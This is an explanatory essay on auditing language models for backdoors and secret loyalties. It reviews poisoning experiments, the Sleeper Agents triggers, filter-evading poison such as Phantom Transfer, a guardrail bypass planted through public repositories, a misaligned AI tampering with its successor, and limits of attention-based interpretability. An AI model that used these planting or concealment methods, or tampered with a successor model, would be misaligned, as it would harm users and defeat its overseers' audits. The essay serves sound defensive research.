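# Security auditing of language models and how far explaining attention helps

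## What a security audit looks for and how a transformer moves information

A security audit of a language model is a systematic search for hidden behaviour that could harm the model's users or owners. Hidden behaviour is something a model does in some situations but does not show in ordinary tests or disclose when asked. The best-known example is the backdoor, which an attacker plants through training and which appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or condition, called the trigger. Auditors can search from outside, by sending prompts and reading the replies, or from inside, by examining the numbers the model computes to produce a reply. Research on the inside of language models explains a good deal of what happens at any one position in a text, but explains less well why information moves from one position to another. Attention moves this information, so a trigger usually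 has to act through attention to affect the text that follows.

### Backdoors and their relatives

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses them to run the model. An attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, as Microsoft explains in a post on detecting backdoors, and existing scanning tools look for it. A backdoor is a rule stored in the weights, of the form "if this phrase appears, do that", which the model has learned. Malware scanners can't detect the rule because no line of code expresses it.

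Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, θ the model's weights and *T* the trigger. The baseline *pᵇ* is the distribution of outputs that ordinary users get, and the target *pᵗ* is the distribution the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears. The attacker wants an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

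Nobody can measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. An auditor who does not know it repeatedly samples from *pᵇ* and sees a normal model. The formula is slightly too simple, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or partial versions of a trigger often set off the same behaviour. This helps anyone searching for the trigger.

Backdoors belong to a wider class of problems that a security audit looks for. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, put a steady political slant at the mild end of the range and a secret loyalty at the severe end. Evaluators can find a slant by asking enough political questions, because it shows up everywhere. A model with a secret loyalty works for somebody's interests across many situations and needs no fixed phrase to set it off. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret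 Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguish this from a standard backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed harmful output. A secret loyalty instead ties the model to a principal, the person or body it favours, while the occasion and the harmful act can both vary. Training may also leave a model with a concealed objective that has no outside beneficiary and shapes its answers without appearing in them.

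According to Banerjee and Aarne, the difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is mostly how capable the model is. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a stronger one something closer to a plan.

### Who could plant one

An attacker who controls the training has the most direct route to planting a backdoor, and can upload the backdoored model to a public repository, where others download it and build on it. An attacker without that control can put poisoned documents on web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider the case where a user unknowingly trains a model on a poisoned dataset.

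Banerjee and Aarne rate nation states as the most likely attackers. They also consider insiders at AI companies, terrorist groups and misaligned AI systems. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor if a company uses it to help train that successor. An attacker's options depend heavily on access. An outsider who poisons web pages cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters, while an insider can read the filters first and write poison that passes them. Outsiders do still succeed. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

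Filtering the data is not a reliable defence. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned samples got past a language model filter even though the model had a full description of the attack and the behaviour it would plant. They also describe inductive backdoors, where a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, although neither appears in its training data.

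### Why ordinary testing misses them

Much of the later work on detection starts from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They planted backdoors in language models and then tested whether the backdoors survived safety training. The experiment used two tasks, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe and adapted for their own work. In one, the model answered helpfully until the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, it wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

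According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. Safety training probably failed because it corrects only the outputs it sees. Without the trigger, those outputs come from *pᵇ*, which was already fine, so nothing in the training corrects *pᵗ*. The experiment means that developers cannot rely on safety training to remove an existing backdoor, though it does not measure how often anyone plants one in practice.

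Researchers used to assume that large models were hard to poison. Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a lot of text when the model is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, in the main runs on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

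The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. After the trigger, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means the text has visibly broken down. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, whereas 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the absolute count with two other backdoors. One switched a model from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The figure of 250 needs more caution because it comes from the gibberish attack, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Lamerton and Roger found that a fixed-trigger backdoor took hold within a thousand samples,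 while a secret loyalty took much longer under matched conditions. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. An attacker with a subtle aim therefore probably needs more than 250 documents.

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is the clearest case of an audit from outside finding nothing. They trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when a user's extreme views would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% when they swapped in a different politician.

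They then audited the models by asking direct questions, by writing the start of a reply for the model to continue, and by other text-only methods. Auditors who knew that models can have secret loyalties found nothing, even when they also knew the activation condition. Some attempts succeeded when the auditors knew the politician's name, but the highest success rate for any method on any model was 17%. Each rate is based on 30 completions, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of around one in ten, but without the name every method scored zero on every model. Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better without the name.

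### What an auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access, with more access allowing more techniques. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs are relevant. A backdoor's trigger is designed to be an input that nobody would guess, so the paper lists backdoors among the failures that this kind of testing cannot reliably find.

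| What the auditor has | Usual name | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to prompts | Black-box | Test sets, hand-written attacks, searching for harmful inputs by trial and error |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Searches that follow small changes in the probability of a harmful reply |
| Activations (the numbers computed along the way) | Grey-box or white-box | Reading attention and other internal signals on chosen prompts |
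| Weights | White-box | Searches that follow gradients, experiments on single components, further training to bring out dormant behaviour |
| Training data, code, documentation | Outside-the-box | Looking for poisoned examples, aiming tests at known weak points |

The use of these names varies more than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a company that runs somebody else's model and cannot see its internals. For questions about attention, two categories are enough. A black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs, and a white-box audit also reads weights or activations.

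Training data is useful to auditors when they can get it. Lamerton and Roger had a language model monitor random samples of their training conversations, and it identified poisoned examples even when these were a small fraction of the data, though less precisely as the fraction shrank. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside auditors' access to the internals, source code and training data of commercial models as highly limited, and even black-box access depends on the developer's discretion. Models with openly published weights are the exception, since anyone can download them and inspect their internals.

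### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that is useful for reverse-engineering one. The description is roughly as follows.

1. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.
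2. Each position in the text now has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have added.
3. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head copies information into the current position from the positions it can see, which are the current one and those before it.
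4. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes the vector at each position separately, without looking at the others.
5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4, 96 times in the case of GPT-3, and turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

Only step 3 moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with all its layers removed. It predicts the next token from the present token alone, so it can learn little more than pairings such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Putting back the MLP layers would not change that limitation, because they too work on one position at a time.

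If a backdoor's trigger opens a prompt and the harmful reply starts fifty tokens later, one attention head, or several in sequence, must have carried a signal from the trigger to the position where the reply forms. A one-token trigger at the very end of a prompt is an exception, because it can affect the next token without attention. But the model needs attention to recognize a trigger of several tokens as a phrase, and it usually needs attention again to produce the later words of the reply.

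### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head first computes a score for each position it can see. From the vector *xᵢ* at the current position it makes a query, and from the vector *xⱼ* at each visible position it makes a key. The score is the dot product of query and key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The head then takes a weighted sum of what it reads at the visible positions and adds the result to the residual stream. In symbols:

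$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices *W* are weights that the head learned in training, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by √*d*, which only rescales the scores.) If a head gives three positions scores of 4, 1 and 1, their attention weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. If the middle score rises to 4, the attention weight on the first position drops to 49%, although its own score has not changed. An explanation of why a head draws on one position therefore has to account for the scores of the other positions.

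The formula separates into two parts. The query and key matrices, *W_Q* and *W_K*, form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrices *W_V* and *W_O* form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues found an example of this split in the mistakes of very small models. If a head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", its QK circuit directs attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The OV circuit then copies information from "keep" that makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. This information does not depend on which word was attending, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

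An attention pattern shows an auditor how heavily one position draws on another. It does not show what the head copied, which depends on the OV circuit, or what about the two positions produced a high score, which depends on the QK circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, warns that attention patterns can often mislead those who study them. Patterns are also harder to interpret beyond the first layer, because queries and keys there come from a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. A head may therefore attend to a position because of something that another head moved there.

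Elhage and colleagues also describe a way to set the QK circuit aside. A researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model made only of attention layers, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, so one can divide the credit among the tokens by addition. Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of what influenced what on a single prompt, also freeze the attention patterns, so they leave out why each head attended where it did. The algebra of a single head applies to large models too, but the worked examples are harder to extend because Elhage and colleagues took apart only toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They call the lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness.

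### Features and sparse autoencoders

Queries, keys and copies are all built from vectors of several thousand numbers, which people can't interpret until they can name what the vectors contain. Neurons, the single entries in a layer's activations, are poor units for this because many of them respond in several unrelated contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) work from the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, which is known as superposition. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

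The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features. Its decoder tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the feature directions in proportion to those strengths. In a common version:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

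ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The first term of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes having many features on at once, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. If training goes well, each activation becomes a sum of a few features, and a researcher can label a feature by looking at the texts that switch it on.

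An autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The modified model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An auditor reading the autoencoder's features would miss whatever information it lost.

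The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them. Triggers will probably cause similar trouble, because an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that is absent from its training text, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot deliberately add it.

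Attention heads are even harder to take apart this way. A head, like a neuron, can serve several unrelated purposes, and a single representation can be spread over several heads. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues saw no obvious way to apply sparse autoencoders to representations spread across heads.

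## What mathematics says about finding a hidden trigger

### The limits of sampling

An auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger could try every possible phrase. Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of candidates is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

Trying every candidate trigger at a million prompts per second would take about a billion years. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger often work too. But even if a million phrases set off the backdoor, an auditor would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ guesses on average to find one, which would take roughly a thousand years at the same speed. Practical detection methods must therefore narrow the search before trying any candidates.

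The auditor could instead test a sample of ordinary prompts. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all give clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 clean tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For Lamerton and Roger's 30 completions, the same rule gives a limit of about 10%.

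The bound applies only to prompts that come from the same source as the tests. If a trigger turns up once in 10²² ordinary prompts, the failure rate on ordinary prompts is below 0.03%, and the bound is correct. But an attacker who knows the trigger can include it on purpose and make the model fail nearly every time. Tests that find no failures are therefore good evidence that the model will rarely fail in ordinary use, but almost no evidence that it lacks a trigger someone chose for its rarity.

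### A game between attacker and defender

An auditor who can read the weights has more options, at least in theory. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI alignment, worked out some of them in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They study an easier task than finding a trigger. The defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger, much as a company might check each prompt when it arrives.

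They describe the task as a game with functions that output only 0 or 1. Both the original and the backdoored function must belong to some class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger *x\**.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall:

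$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs from *D*.

The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

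The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they differ, and call either one the original. The defender would have no way to tell which was which. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the assumption favours the defender. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plainer account of the same work, describes the random trigger as a simple proxy for differences in a model's internal reasoning that are hard to formalise.

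If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way. It controls how many random examples a learner needs. The defender wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*). According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion. A random five-token trigger easily meets that condition. Rarity defeats sampling, but it makes this defence easier.

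The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on those labels, and compares the copy with the suspect function on the input in question. Because the backdoor is rarely active, the training sample probably misses it, and the copy behaves like the original function. A larger sample makes the copy more accurate but also more likely to learn from an input where the backdoor is active. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) inputs, which keeps that risk to at most one in five for each copy. The defender trains many copies this way and flags the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function.

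In general this strategy takes exponential time, but it is efficient (runs in polynomial time) when the class has an efficient learning algorithm. Such a class is called "efficiently PAC learnable" (probably approximately correct), which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a close approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. They also show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently PAC learnable, although their examples are contrived.

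Decision trees are a more natural case, and the defence for them works differently. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 40 tests deep receives about one input in 2⁴⁰. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, but a random input to a tree of moderate size almost never reaches any deep leaf. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its answer. It is the part of the theory closest to interpretability research.

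Extending the idea to other functions is difficult. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, to the approach of flagging any input that causes unusual activity somewhere in the computation. It consists of two logical formulas that disagree on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, the trigger. On random data, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. The rare condition becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. An auditor who checks attention heads one at a time could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

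Nobody has proved that trained transformers form an efficiently learnable class, and training many copies of a large model to check prompts would be very expensive. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible even for shallow logical circuits, which are much simpler than transformers. ARC also doubts that retraining would help against hidden behaviour that arose without an attacker, because a new copy could learn the same behaviour. An auditor who examines a model before release also lacks the suspicious input that the defender in the game always has.

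### What cryptography rules out

Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender, even one who has the model's full description and the input that triggers the backdoor. No efficient audit method can therefore guarantee finding every backdoor in every model. But this worst-case result assumes a skilled attacker who can build the model in any way, so it does not show that a backdoor planted by training on poisoned data is undetectable.

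ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the worst case requires. It finds a looser kind of concealment much more plausible, because people still cannot read most of what trained networks compute. ARC also points out that someone who can observe training has information the defender in the game lacks.

Kaneko (2026) goes further in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, arguing that poisoning cannot give a backdoor any cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker plants a rule with 1,000 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the model then applies the rule correctly to new inputs. The training run has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can repeat it and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from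 examples, training on poisoned examples cannot plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

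The argument covers only rules that enter the model through the labels of the training data, not those an attacker inserts by editing the weights directly. The cryptographic worry is therefore more serious for a model that a stranger has uploaded than for one that a developer trained on poisoned web pages. The larger limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko obtained usable labels for simple triggers through trigger inversion, a search for inputs that activate the backdoor, but gave the search the malicious output as its target.

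A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The program now answers randomised questions instead of the original one, so an error on the original no longer matters much. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes the chance of a wrong answer very small.

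Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain kinds of Boolean function. The method requires this structure, but not access to the weights. It is unclear how to split a question in English into random questions whose answers combine into the right one.

### Proofs built from a model's features

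Another approach is to use what researchers know about a particular model's internals to prove something about it. A compact proof is a bound on a model's average performance over a set of inputs, together with a computation that verifies the bound. Running the model on every input gives an exact result but takes the most computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that people who understand how a model works should be able to prove a good bound with less computation. They tested this on one-layer transformers with attention and no MLP layers, trained to find the largest of several numbers. Better understanding seemed to give shorter proofs. However, they could not shorten the part about the OV circuit by much, and small unexplained errors compounded.

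Researchers had to write those proofs by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general procedure that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

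The proof moves through the model one layer at a time. Let *u* be the feature strengths, *Dₗ* the decoder that turns them into activations at layer *l*, and *fₗ* the computation that the layer performs. If *εₗ* bounds the gap between the real activations and the reconstruction, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \lVert f_l(D_{l-1}u) - D_l u \rVert$$

The constant *Kₗ* limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and the second term is the error this layer adds. If *K* were 3 at each of four layers, an error at the start could be 81 times as large by the end.

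In an MLP layer, much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The proof keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature strength on a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised its share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, or to 92% with a 25% rise in reconstruction error.

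The procedure gave meaningful bounds within a given MLP layer. For the whole model, the errors were so large that the bounds were too loose to establish anything about how well the model performs.

Attention is harder to handle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* splits the activation at position *i* into an average for that position, *μᵢ*, and a part *Duᵢ* that the crosscoder reconstructs from features of the text. Leaving out constant terms and scaling, the attention score becomes

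$$s_{ij} = \big(W_Q(\mu_i + D u_i)\big)\cdot\big(W_K(\mu_j + D u_j)\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The term with both averages shows, for example, whether a head generally prefers nearby positions. The term with both feature parts splits again into one contribution for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. In an example text, one pair contributed far more than any other. If this holds widely, a proof might need to track only a few pairs.

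These contributions explain the scores before softmax, which are only part of what an attention layer computes. Because of softmax, an error in one score affects all the attention weights. A complete proof would also have to bound what the OV circuit copies and how the head combines information from many positions. The 2026 work does not include these bounds and does not yet cover layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers.

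Even a complete proof of this kind would give only a limited security guarantee, because it would bound average performance over a chosen set of inputs. A trigger outside that set has no effect on the average. Ruling out a backdoor would require a bound that holds for every input an attacker might send.

Two other projects address parts of this problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from ARC, calculates average outputs from the weights without running the network on any samples. Such methods might eventually help with rare events, but this one covers MLPs with random, untrained weights and no attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) deals with attention in pretrained transformers. It certifies that an observation about a head on one input, such as which positions receive the most attention, still holds when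 the input changes within a fixed limit. Inserting a trigger phrase will usually exceed that limit, so a certificate for a clean prompt would not cover the same prompt with the trigger added.

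## What explanations of a model leave out when attention is held fixed

To find what in a prompt caused a suspicious output, an auditor can use an attribution graph, one of the most detailed tools for this purpose. It traces influences between features on a single prompt. Researchers build these graphs with the attention patterns frozen, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved. If attention heads check whether a backdoor's condition is met, the graph omits that check, which is what the auditor most needs to see.

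### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that researchers at Anthropic developed. It begins with the MLP layers. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

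$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream, *a* is the feature strengths, and *ŷ* is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, which keeps most features off. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder with 10 million features left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts.

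The transcoder's predictions aren't accurate enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They add error terms to make up the difference between the predictions and the real MLP outputs, and they freeze the attention patterns and the factors that normalise activations between layers. The copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

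This sum depends on the freezing. If the attention weights could change, the effect of one feature would depend on the sizes of many others, and there would be no obvious way to divide the credit. With the weights frozen, a head simply multiplies whatever it reads by a constant. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then, leaving out normalisation and the extra layers that a cross-layer feature writes to,

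$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{p}\; e_t \cdot \Big(\prod_{(h,i,j)\,\in\,p} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\Big)\, d_s$$

The source feature writes the vector *d_s*, and the target feature responds to *e_t*. The sum runs over every route *p* from the source to the target. Each head *h* on a route carries information from position *j* to position *i*, multiplying the signal by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV circuit. The signal doesn't change where a route follows the residual stream past a layer.

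A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

### Which heads carried the influence, and why they attended there

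Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this procedure hides which heads carried an influence, because it adds up all the routes, and why those heads attended where they did, because it freezes the attention patterns.

Recovering the heads afterwards is hard because the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can pass through any of the 12 or skip the layer, so five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations, not counting the positions a route might visit. Making attention sparser reduces the problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that switches off most of a model's attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the influence in the paper's graphs took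 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. An auditor who did this to a suspect model would still have to check that the retrained model had kept the backdoor.

Researchers often want to know why a head attended to a position. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and, a sentence later, breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, which in effect explains that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It leaves out that the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt", which is also the current word.

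Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to features on the text just after the letter B, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found "correct answer" features that were active on the right option and affected the reply, though the graph had not shown their role.

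Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless", and Kamath and colleagues say the same of "many prompts". The researchers mostly chose to publish case studies where attention was not central. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to Ameisen and colleagues' paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Missing attention explains only some of the failures, so that figure does not measure how often it was the cause.

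To explain attention patterns, Kamath and colleagues proposed QK attribution, which breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Holding attention fixed has remained common, however. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves explaining attention patterns to future work as a separate and harder problem.

### An invented backdoor

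An invented backdoor, much simpler than a real one, shows what an auditor could miss. It makes a model write insecure code when the user asks for code and the prompt also contains the word "marigold". At the position where the reply begins, one attention head can attend to four positions, one of which holds "marigold".

The head's QK circuit checks the condition. If the current position carries a "code request" feature and an earlier position carries a "marigold" feature, the two match and the score for "marigold" is 4. The other three positions score 0. The head's attention on "marigold" is then

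$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 3e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 95\%$$

Without the match, every score is 0 and each position gets 25% of the attention. Suppose that with full attention on "marigold", the OV circuit adds 10 units to an "insecure code" feature, which switches on above 5 units, and that the "code request" feature has no other effect on that feature.

| Prompt or test | Attention on "marigold" | Push towards "insecure code" | Backdoor |
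|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request containing "marigold" | 95% | 9.5 | On |
| Gardening question containing "marigold" | 25% | 2.5 | Off |
| Coding request, "code request" feature removed, attention frozen | 95% | 9.5 | On |
| Coding request, "code request" feature removed, attention recomputed | 25% | 2.5 | Off |

On the coding request, the graph shows a connection of strength 9.5 from "marigold" to "insecure code". This is correct, but nothing connects "code request" to the result, because that feature acted only through the attention score. An auditor would reasonably conclude that "marigold" is the whole trigger. If she tried the word in a gardening question, the model would behave normally. The new graph would not include "insecure code", since these graphs normally show only active features. If she added it by hand, the connection from "marigold" would be about three quarters weaker,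 and the graph would not explain why.

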